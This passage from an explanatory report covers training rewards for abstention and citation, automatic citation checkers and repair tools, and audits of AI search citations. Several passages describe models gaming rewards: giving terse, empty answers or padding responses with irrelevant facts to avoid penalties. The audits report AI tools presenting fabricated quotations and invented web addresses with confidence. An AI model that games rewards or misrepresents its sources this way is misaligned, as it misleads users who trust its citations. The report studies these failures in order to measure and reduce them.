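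Wei and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-level scheme gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the difference. Under the three-level scheme, the abstention scores above the average and becomes more likely with training. In a group of mostly correct answers, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn to abstain on some questions but not all.

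These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Training | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None, prompt only | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
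| Three-level reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without this training, giving the model documents produced more correct answers and fewer abstentions but did not reduce wrong answers. The two-level reward then raised correct answers further but almost eliminated abstention. With documents, the three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds compared with the prompt alone. It also produced more correct answers, though about eight points fewer than the two-level reward.

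The choice of reward for abstaining is partly a matter of preference. Wei and colleagues tried −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which by the arithmetic above put the break-even confidence at 25%, 50% and 75%. On one set of questions, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8% as the reward rose, and correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They recommend zero because it gives the best "truthfulness", which they define as the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as zero, just as the recommended reward does. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the +0.5 setting scores higher, by about 52 to 49. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also varies the abstention reward, and finds that moderate values reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger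 models.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the reward for refusing separately for each question. It first measures how often a version of the search agent that never abstains gets the question right. The reward for refusing is then roughly one minus that rate, less a penalty that changes during training. This comes to about 0.8 for a question the agent gets right 20% of the time, and about 0.1 for one it gets right 90% of the time. The measured rates may go out of date as the agent improves. Wei and colleagues added a similar advance measurement to their three-level reward and found no benefit, which they attributed to this problem.

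These abstention rewards don't test grounding. A correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from memory or from the documents, and an abstention gets the same reward whether the passage was missing or the model failed to interpret it.

### Rewards for agreeing with retrieved text

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer to match, so Chen and colleagues fetch web documents related to the response and use another language model, the verifier, to check whether anything in the response contradicts them. The reward is 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Only the verifier receives the documents, so this method improves what the trained model states from parametric memory but does not teach it to read sources.

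They compared this all-or-nothing reward with VeriScore, which gives partial credit for the share of claims that the documents support. In Qwen3-8B's long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 40.6% with VeriScore and to 37.5% with the all-or-nothing reward. The two rewards differed more in their effect on helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges the quality of answers to general requests, VeriScore training lowered the score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the all-or-nothing reward lowered it only to 53.9. The VeriScore-trained model added true but irrelevant facts or retreated to safe generalities, both of which can raise the share of supported claims.

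The all-or-nothing reward made biographies much shorter, mostly by removing errors. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. When told to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so it had been abstaining on some questions it could answer correctly.

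A model can also exploit this reward by saying almost nothing, since such an answer avoids contradictions. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. When Chen and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model learned to write brief, uninformative replies.

The reward also requires only that the fetched pages not contradict an answer, which is a weaker standard than requiring them to support it. A made-up detail about an obscure trial receives the full reward if none of the pages mentions it. Chen and colleagues dropped training prompts for which they found fewer than three documents, which probably excludes many of the obscure subjects on which models invent most.

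### Rewards for citing and quoting

Zhang and colleagues reward search agents for showing their evidence. Suppose the question is who founded the company that makes the drug in a 412-patient trial. A language model splits the question into single facts: which drug the trial tested, which company makes it, and who founded that company. For each fact, a judge model checks that the final response names the people or things involved and that the cited pages support the fact. The fact must also connect to the final answer through other supported facts, so that the agent gets no credit for well-sourced but irrelevant facts.

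The reward is then

0.7 × C + 0.3 × C × (share of facts that pass / best share in the group)

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer with no supported facts earns 0.7. One with the best evidence in its group earns 1, even if that evidence is incomplete. A wrong answer earns nothing however well the agent cites it.

Rewarding evidence also improved accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. When allowed twice as much text as in training, a 30-billion-parameter model got 20.5% of questions right after imitation training alone. Adding the answer-only reward lowered this to 18.9%, while adding the citation reward raised it to 24.8%. With the same amount of text as in training, both rewards improved accuracy, and the citation reward's lead was smaller (17.9% against 16.0%).

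The reward requires that the agent retrieved the pages it cites and that those pages support the facts. These are two of the three conditions that Wallat and colleagues set for a faithful citation. The reward does not test the third, that the page influenced the answer. The judge also checks the facts against all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can still pass. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited addresses per response, to stop agents from earning credit by citing everything. An honest "I couldn't find it" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the agent still has an incentive to guess.

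*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to either quote the sentences it relies on or declare the evidence insufficient, in which case it may still answer from memory with a warning. For some training questions, the researchers include the supporting passage. For others, they replace it with passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

A correctly formatted response earns 0.5, and choosing correctly between quoting the evidence and warning that it is insufficient adds 1. If the evidence is sufficient, the model earns more when its quote and answer overlap with the reference wording. If the supporting passage is missing but the model remembers the right answer, it earns 0.5 for presenting that answer as grounded and 1.5 for giving the warning. *TruthRL* would give the remembered answer the full reward.

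Word overlap is a crude measure, though. A summary that drops the word "not" overlaps almost completely with the correct one, and a different passage that supports the answer equally well scores poorly. GRACE also doesn't score answers the model gives from memory after a warning, so the reward does not make those answers more accurate.

### Tests with a supplied document

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to measure whether models keep to a given document. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* describes 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each requiring a detailed response. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, judge models first check whether the response addresses the request, and then whether the document fully supports it. Without the first check, a model could score well by writing very little, as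 Chen and colleagues' model learned to do. The benchmark combines scores from several judges because a judge may give higher scores to models from its own family.

Of the 13 models that LLM Stats lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 87.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 85.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore fell short on about one response in eight, even with the document in its input. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Google DeepMind (2025) has since replaced the test with FACTS Grounding v2, so the older percentages should not be compared with v2 scores.

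A model can do well on answerable requests and still invent an answer when the document has none. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests this by asking each question twice, once with sufficient text and once with key information missing, so a model that always answers or always declines fails one version of every question. Most of the 39 models tested, from seven families, leaned strongly towards answering, and most of their errors were made-up answers to questions that the text could not settle. As of October 2026, rewards for abstention had evidently not fixed the problem in most models.

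The same work warns that if the answerable and unanswerable training examples come from different sources, a model can learn to recognise the source without checking whether the text is sufficient to answer the question. GRACE's method of swapping the passages while keeping the same kind of question should reduce this risk.

### What training can take away

Training a model to abstain can make it abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues also tested an older method, R-Tuning. They had a model try each training question 256 times, changed the target answer to "I don't know" for those it never got right, and fine-tuned it on the relabelled set. On grade-school mathematics problems, which were not part of that training, the model then declined 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0%. The three-level reward avoided this, with 84.6% right, so whether a model becomes too cautious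 depends on the training method.

This training can also leave general ability largely intact. Chen and colleagues report that their all-or-nothing reward caused no loss in instruction following, mathematics or coding. That is roughly true of the averages, although Qwen3-8B's score on one instruction-following test fell from 87.2 to 85.2. They also stopped training whenever a version lost more than 10% on any of their ability tests, so the result partly reflects that stopping rule.

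Correct knowledge that isn't in the documents is harder to preserve. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The claim follows from what is on record about the presidents, but there may be no sentence to quote, and supporting it directly would mean listing every president's occupations. A system that must quote a short passage for each claim has to leave such statements out. As a compromise, GRACE lets the model answer from memory with a warning, which keeps the knowledge available but leaves the reader to judge it. If the doctor's twelve papers don't mention a well-known interaction between the new drug and a common painkiller, an assistant that keeps strictly to them won't mention it either, even if the model learned about it in training.

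## How citations are attached and checked

A model that uses only the doctor's twelve papers still has to cite the right one for each sentence, and somebody has to check that it did. Developers can have the model cite as it writes, choose its evidence before it writes, or add citations after the answer is finished.

### Before, during or after writing

Most systems add citations as they write the answer. The prompt contains numbered passages, and the model writes "[1]" the same way it writes any other word. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) call this generative citation in *Citation Failure in LLMs*. It is fast because a single pass produces both the answer and its citations. But the method doesn't ensure that the number matches the passage containing the fact, so the model can get the number wrong just as it can get a date wrong.

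A system can link each sentence to its source by choosing the evidence first. The model selects passages and then writes each sentence from one of them. WebGPT worked similarly, writing its answers from saved quotes. The method usually takes several model calls per answer, and if the selection step misses a passage, the answer can't cite it.

Citing afterwards means writing a draft and then searching for passages that match each sentence. This works with any model, even one that wrote the draft from memory, but it risks post-rationalization because the system picks its sources after it has written the answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested this method with ChatGPT on ambiguous factual questions. Drafts from memory contained 38.3% of the expected short answers, almost as many as drafts written from retrieved passages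 (40.4%). But the citations fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences in the drafts from memory, compared with 73.6% when the model had the passages and cited as it wrote. Gao and colleagues found that the drafts from memory were often correct but hard to match because they did not resemble any retrieved passage.

A correct answer can also have incomplete citations. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. If the model gives that date but cites only the second document, the reader has no evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

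One study tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored citations only where the answer was correct. Models tended to cite too little. When a single document contained the answer, GPT-5.2 cited it every time, but when the answer required a chain of two to four documents, it cited 87.0% of the necessary ones, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B cited 54.3%.

### Comparing citation during and after writing

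Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly every method. They measured correctness by comparing each answer's citations with a reference list and taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. These are the results for the plainest methods that use retrieval:

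| Dataset | Correctness, during | Correctness, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific citations) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage than citing during writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three. The trade-off was largest for the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where citing during writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while citing afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. But on ALCE, the elaborate method that cites afterwards scored higher on both, with 42% correctness versus 21%, and 75% coverage versus 37%. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses and citing during writing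 for strict claim verification.

The coverage figures are hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues define coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet report 27% coverage and 88% recall for the same method on FEVER. One of the elaborate methods also adds step-by-step reasoning and the other adds repeated searches, so they differ in more than timing. Human evaluators did favor citing after writing, finding every claim properly backed in 78% of those responses, compared with 69% for citing during writing.

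*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports the opposite trade-off. Llama 3.1 70B's own citations had 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision on ALCE. When a small add-on to another model attached citations to the same answers afterwards, recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%, so timing alone doesn't determine whether a system cites too much or too little.

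### Checking a citation step by step

Suppose the assistant writes, "The trial enrolled 412 patients, of whom 150 dropped out [1][4]." A checker first splits the sentence into two claims, one about enrolment and one about dropouts, and rewrites each so that it names the trial. Gao and colleagues' ALCE benchmark instead treats each sentence as one statement. Finer splitting shows which part of a sentence is wrong, but the splitter can drop a claim, which then goes unchecked. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing legal answers, acknowledges that its human annotators could not detect dropped claims because they labeled claims the tool had already split.

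The checker then pairs each claim with the passages its sentence cites. Both claims get [1] and [4], because the citation marks don't show which paper is cited for which claim. ALCE joins all the cited passages into one text, so two papers can together support a sentence that neither supports alone.

Next the software fetches the text. For a web citation, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) counts a link as accessible if the server returns the standard success code. That code proves only that something is at the address, possibly a login page. Long papers are also difficult to check. Many entailment models can process only about 512 tokens at a time, according to *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025), so a checker using one has to select part of the paper and may select the wrong part.

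The support test checks whether the passage establishes the claim. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, does only this. It is trained on labeled pairs of texts to classify whether one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. ALCE uses one called TRUE, with 11 billion parameters. The alternative is a language-model judge, a general model given written instructions for the check. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it defines the series as an infinite sum, so the claim fails on support.

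Finally, the checker combines the verdicts into scores. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the text P entails the sentence s, and 0 if it doesn't. In ALCE, a sentence has a recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and

φ(all the passages it cites, s) = 1

Otherwise its recall is 0. A citation c is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations can support it without c:

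φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages, s) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Citation recall for the answer is the average over sentences, and citation precision is the average over citations. Here is an invented answer with five sentences that need support:

| Sentence | Citations | Do the cited papers fully support it? | Citations that count |
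|---|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 412 patients. | [1] | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 150 patients dropped out. | [2][3] | Yes, but [3] is about another trial | 1 of 2 |
| All the patients were adults. | [1] | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| All side effects were mild. | [4] | No, [4] reports two severe reactions | 0 of 1 |
| The drug works in children. | [5] | No, [5] does not mention children | 0 of 1 |

The papers fully support three of the five sentences, so citation recall is 0.60. Three of the six citations contribute to a supported sentence, so citation precision is 0.50. Researchers often report the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, which is about 0.55 here.

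A system can get almost perfect recall and precision by copying the top search result word for word and citing it, even if the answer is useless. Gao and colleagues therefore also score fluency and whether the answer contains the expected facts. A smaller flaw is that if one paper fully supports a sentence and another supports half of it, ALCE's precision rule counts the second as irrelevant, although a reader might find it helpful.

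### What checker errors do to the results

Every score above depends on φ being right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker examines 1,000 claims, 300 of them unsupported. It catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Passes | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Unsupported | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

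The check cuts the share of unsupported claims from 30% to 8.7% (60 of the 690 that pass), so a reader who takes a pass as proof will still be wrong about one time in twelve. A system that deletes all 310 flagged claims would also lose 70 that are supported.

The checker estimates the overall failure rate at 31%, close to the true 30%, even though it misjudged 130 individual claims, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A checker can therefore be good enough to score a system but still be unreliable about any particular citation.

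False alarms also become a larger share of the flags as the answers improve. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, the same checker would flag 40 of those 50, along with 95 supported claims. About 70% of the flags would be mistakes, and a person reviewing them might well stop reading carefully.

### How accurate the checkers are

Gao and colleagues found that TRUE's judgments matched human ones 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that happens by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. The invented checker above matches the truth on 87% of claims and has a kappa of about 0.69, so it is a reasonable approximation of TRUE on recall.

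The human and automatic averages also agreed much more closely than the individual verdicts did. For ChatGPT on the ambiguous factual questions, citation recall was 74.7% according to human evaluators and 75.3% according to ALCE. The gap widened when Gao and colleagues had the model write four answers and kept the one with the best automatic recall. ALCE's figure rose by 8.6 points, but the human figure rose by only 4.6. Nearly half of the apparent gain came from choosing answers that the checker rated more favorably than people did. A developer who uses a checker to train a model or filter its answers should probably measure the result with a different checker or with human evaluators.

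Fine distinctions are a common source of error when models check citations. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) found that a version of GPT-3.5 trained for this task scored only about 80%. They examined more than 300 of its errors and traced most of them to nuanced information or to differences between what the model and the human annotators could see. Buchmann and Gurevych cite work in which the accuracy of automatic evaluators drops to about 50% in complex cases.

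Newer judges do better, although the result depends on which human they are compared with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three language-model judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with another on 80.4% to 90.2%. The annotators labeled different sets of claims, so part of the gap may come from the claims themselves. But some disagreement with a judge is about how much a source has to establish. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled.

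More detailed verdicts make agreement harder. The legal tool in *GANDR* assigns one of four labels to each claim. Two law-trained annotators chose the same label 88.5% of the time (kappa 0.846). When they agreed, the tool's label matched theirs only 45.8% of the time (kappa 0.275). The tool often flagged the same claims as the annotators did for lacking adequate support, but labeled the problem differently. Such a tool is more useful for deciding which claims a lawyer should reread than for deciding how to fix them.

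*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* used six language-model judges to label citations in long research reports. The judges disagreed on 378 decisions, 263 about whether the source was relevant and 115 about whether it supported the claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that having several models vote cannot settle these disagreements. Each model has its own threshold for support, and only a set of human-labeled examples can show which threshold is right, not an average of them.

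Checkers also differ in how they treat a claim that the source neither confirms nor denies. ALCE counts it as unsupported. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, found that unsupported claims were the most common failure and the hardest for NLI scoring to detect. It attributes this to the difference between a claim that the source supports and one that merely doesn't contradict it. Chen and colleagues' training reward has the same weakness.

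A checker can also be too strict. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o sentences from computer science papers and asked it to judge the sources that the human authors had cited. GPT-4o accepted 16% to 17% of the correct citations when given only the abstract, and 36% to 38% when given the full text. It never accepted a wrong citation, but it sometimes rejected a correct one because of a small difference in terminology. Researchers who used such a judge to filter training data would discard most of the good citations.

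### Repairing citations

Finding a bad citation is useful mainly if the system can replace it or remove the claim. The right choice depends on whether the model invented the fact or just cited the wrong source for it. Maheshwari and colleagues at Amazon had experts audit answers from a retrieval product. Across four language models, 67% to 91% of the facts that the cited source did not confirm appeared in another retrieved document.

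Their system, CiteFix, cuts the answer at its citation marks and compares each piece with every retrieved document. If the piece had two citations, CiteFix replaces them with the two documents that match best. One simple version scores a match as

0.8 × word overlap with the document + 0.2 × the document's relevance to the question

Human auditors evaluated each version on 50 questions. They counted an answer as accurate only if it scored at least 80% on relevance, correctness and completeness and had at most one invented fact. For the cheapest of the three large models, this simple formula increased the share of accurate answers by a relative 15.5%. The increase was 15.8% with a trained matching model and only 1.9% when a language model was asked to choose the source. The simple formula took about 0.015 seconds per piece, while the language model took 1.6.

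CiteFix always returns as many citations as it found, so it also gives an invented fact the closest-looking document. A document can share many words with a claim without supporting it. CiteFix repaired most of the misplaced citations in that model's answers, so the share of unconfirmed facts that were inventions rose from about a fifth to about two thirds. Those inventions remained, with citations that might look more convincing.

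In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) have a model draft an answer with citations, then test each statement with TRUE and delete those that fail. The model also notes anything useful in each passage separately, and TRUE checks these notes too. The model then merges the statements that pass into a final answer and keeps their citations. VeriCite does not check the answer again after this step.

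VeriCite raised citation F1 by 6 to 12 points over ordinary prompting, averaged across four question sets, for five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. ALCE's measures normally rely on TRUE, which is also VeriCite's verifier, so some of this gain may have the same cause as the inflated scores in Gao and colleagues' test. But F1 was almost the same when Qian and colleagues replaced TRUE with DeepSeek-R1 (79.2 against 80.1), which suggests that most of the gain is real. F1 was 73.0 when the small model that wrote the answers also verified them.

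Better citations did not make the answers more correct. In one test, removing the TRUE checks lowered citation F1 from 77.7 to 68.9 but left the share of expected answers unchanged at 41.6%. On ELI5, whose questions need long explanations, all five models covered slightly fewer of the expected points with VeriCite than with ordinary prompting. Some of the statements VeriCite deleted were probably correct.

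When none of the retrieved documents supports a claim, the system has to search again. Choi and colleagues' agent, CiteGuard, takes a sentence with a missing citation and looks for the paper that belongs there. It can request the surrounding sentences and search the text of papers, so it doesn't have to rely on titles and abstracts or open a PDF. On 130 excerpts from computer science papers, it found the original citation 68.1% of the time with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 69.2% for people. With GPT-4o it found 45.1%, about ten points more than an earlier agent using the same model.

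With Kimi-K2, CiteGuard found 59.7% of the computer science citations but only 28.3% of those in 20 biomedical excerpts. These scores count only the paper the author originally cited, although other papers may support the sentence equally well. When Choi and colleagues also counted alternatives that human experts accepted, the first suggestion was acceptable 71.6% of the time with either DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi-K2.

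### Real evidence about the wrong drug

A citation can pass all these checks even if the cited evidence is about a different drug. Suppose the doctor asks about the new drug, and the search also returns a trial of an older one. The assistant writes "Symptoms improved in 40% of patients [3]" under a heading with the new drug's name. Paper [3] is real and reports that figure, but for the older drug.

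*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a preprint from the medical AI company Lunit, studies this failure. The name describes the effect on the reader and does not imply that the model intends to deceive. In a test designed to provoke the error, 13 models made it at rates between 8% and 87% under the hardest conditions. Extra training on medical text did not prevent the error, and medical models made it at rates as high as 86.7%. In a deployed system, Caruzzo and colleagues found the error in 7.8% of 740 drug–disease pairs, and in 13.6% of those with recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published trials, so a search may be more likely to return evidence about older drugs.

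They also removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing one drug's results to another, but every remaining failure was a fabrication. Filtering out the misleading papers would therefore not be enough unless the model also learned to report that it had found no evidence.

Caruzzo and colleagues call the error invisible to faithfulness, hallucination and citation checks, but that probably depends on how the checker splits the answer. Paper [3] supports "Symptoms improved in 40% of patients" but not "Symptoms improved in 40% of patients taking the new drug", which a good entailment check should reject. Rashkin and colleagues require each statement to make sense on its own, which would bring the drug's name back into the claim. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes an automatic check that caught a bad citation. A system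 had cited a paper on myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, for a claim about Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. A GPT-4.1 judge marked the citation as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim every time it appeared in the sample. But the judge gave the same verdict to some good citations, because it had only the abstracts and the supporting facts were in the full papers.

Caruzzo and colleagues propose a separate check that the cited evidence concerns the drug or disease in the question. Against human labels, 97.0% of the cases it flagged were real errors, and it caught 98.7% of all such errors. But evidence about the right drug can come from the wrong patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which a claim concerns olaparib, a cancer drug, as maintenance treatment after a first course of chemotherapy, but the cited passage reports a good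 result in patients whose cancer had already come back. A check that compares only drug and disease names would pass this citation.

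## How often cited sources fail to support the answer

Audits of AI search products have repeatedly found links to pages that never existed and links to real pages that don't contain the claim. These failures are much simpler to catch than a citation to a source about the right drug but the wrong patients, which only a specialist would notice.

In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited search engines that write cited answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in those answers. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as a share of cited statements. These are different measures, because the first counts a sentence without a citation as unsupported and the second excludes it.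 Differences like this explain much of the disagreement among later audits, whose failure rates range from a few percent to over 90%.

### Wrong and missing sources in news answers

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools for Columbia Journalism Review. They gave each tool excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search could find the original of every excerpt in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across its 200 queries, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages.

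The test behind the 60% figure asked chatbots to trace quotations, which people rarely do, so the figure is not a rate of unsupported claims. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites. But a tool that can't find an article should say so, and most of them didn't. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. The testers ran each query only once, so repeating the test would probably give somewhat different numbers.

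*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, used questions that people really ask. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover 2,709 answers to 30 shared questions, which the broadcasters collected in May and June 2025. Journalists found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of these answers, meaning that the cited source did not support the claim, that there was no source, or that the answer described its sources wrongly or in a way nobody could check. They found significant accuracy problems in 20%.

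The 31% average includes large differences between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%.

In late May 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April, and one of its two links went to Wikipedia's page about Yle. Perplexity answered a BBC question about a strike in Birmingham with two quotations that the cited articles did not contain and a third that it had reworded. The quotations had significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations.

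The raters knew their own coverage well, but they worked for organizations in dispute with AI companies over its use. The assistants were told to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have encouraged them to attribute claims from other sources to it.

A comparison of BBC answers alone suggests some improvement. The share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the first round included paid versions and the samples were small (362 and 237 answers). Sourcing problems stayed at about 47% for Gemini and fell to between 10% and 15% for the other three assistants. There does not seem to have been a later round. In July 2026, the EBU was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

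### Partly supported medical claims

SourceCheckup, an automated check by Wu and colleagues (2025), tests whether the sources that models cite for medical statements support those statements. According to the summary of its results in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

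A response fails this test if any of its statements fails, so responses fail much more often than individual statements. If 30% of statements were unsupported and these were distributed at random, 83% of five-statement responses would contain at least one unsupported statement.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) covers 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real papers and trials while answering unsolved biomedical questions. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. The failure rate is therefore 16% if partial support counts as support and 63% if it doesn't. When another model judged the same citations, the share with no support fell to 10.6%.

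### Addresses that never existed

Invented references became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT was then writing references from what it had learned in training. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found invented references in 55% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. Web search should remove this problem, since a search engine returns real addresses for the model to copy.

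Rao and colleagues found that retrieval doesn't completely stop AI systems from citing made-up web addresses. They collected the addresses that ten models and agents cited in answers to a set of research questions, and tested whether each one loaded. They looked for the failed addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a dead address stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it did not. Between 5% and 18% of addresses failed to load, depending on the system, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed.

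The paper calls these rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive is incomplete. A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented.

Dead links can be stale, meaning the page once existed, or invented, and the two kinds suggest different causes. Four of OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so every dead address they gave was apparently invented, possibly because the models sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, a system that searches over many steps and writes a long cited report, were stale. A fresher search index might fix those links, though a better model wouldn't.

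Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents invent a larger share of the addresses they cite than ordinary search models do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But the comparison includes only two such agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. Google's agent invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's invented 3.5%, a lower rate than that of most ordinary search models. The difference probably has more to do with how Google built its agent than with deep research in general.

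A second test covered 168,021 links from answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was highest in healthcare and medicine, at 17.4%, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program, urlhealth, that requests an address and checks the archive if the server reports that the page is missing. They let three models call it while answering 435 questions and replace any links it flagged. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also report that 1.8% of the addresses GPT-5.1 proposed were probably invented, so its final rate of 0.6% may be less impressive than it looks.

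The program could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, usually because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links were dead.

### Real pages that do not contain the claim

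A working link is weak evidence that the page supports the sentence citing it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Their software extracted each sentence with its citation, opened the page, and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgments.

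| Models | Links that worked | Pages on topic | Sentences that passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 94–100% | 81–96% | 39–77% |
| 3 open-weight models | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best fact-check score, 76.8%, and GPT-5 Mini had the lowest among the 11 commercial models, 38.9%. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links, but the pages it cited supported only 47.7% of its sentences. A reader who clicks a few links to check that they work and look relevant would have little reason to suspect that about half the sentences lack support.

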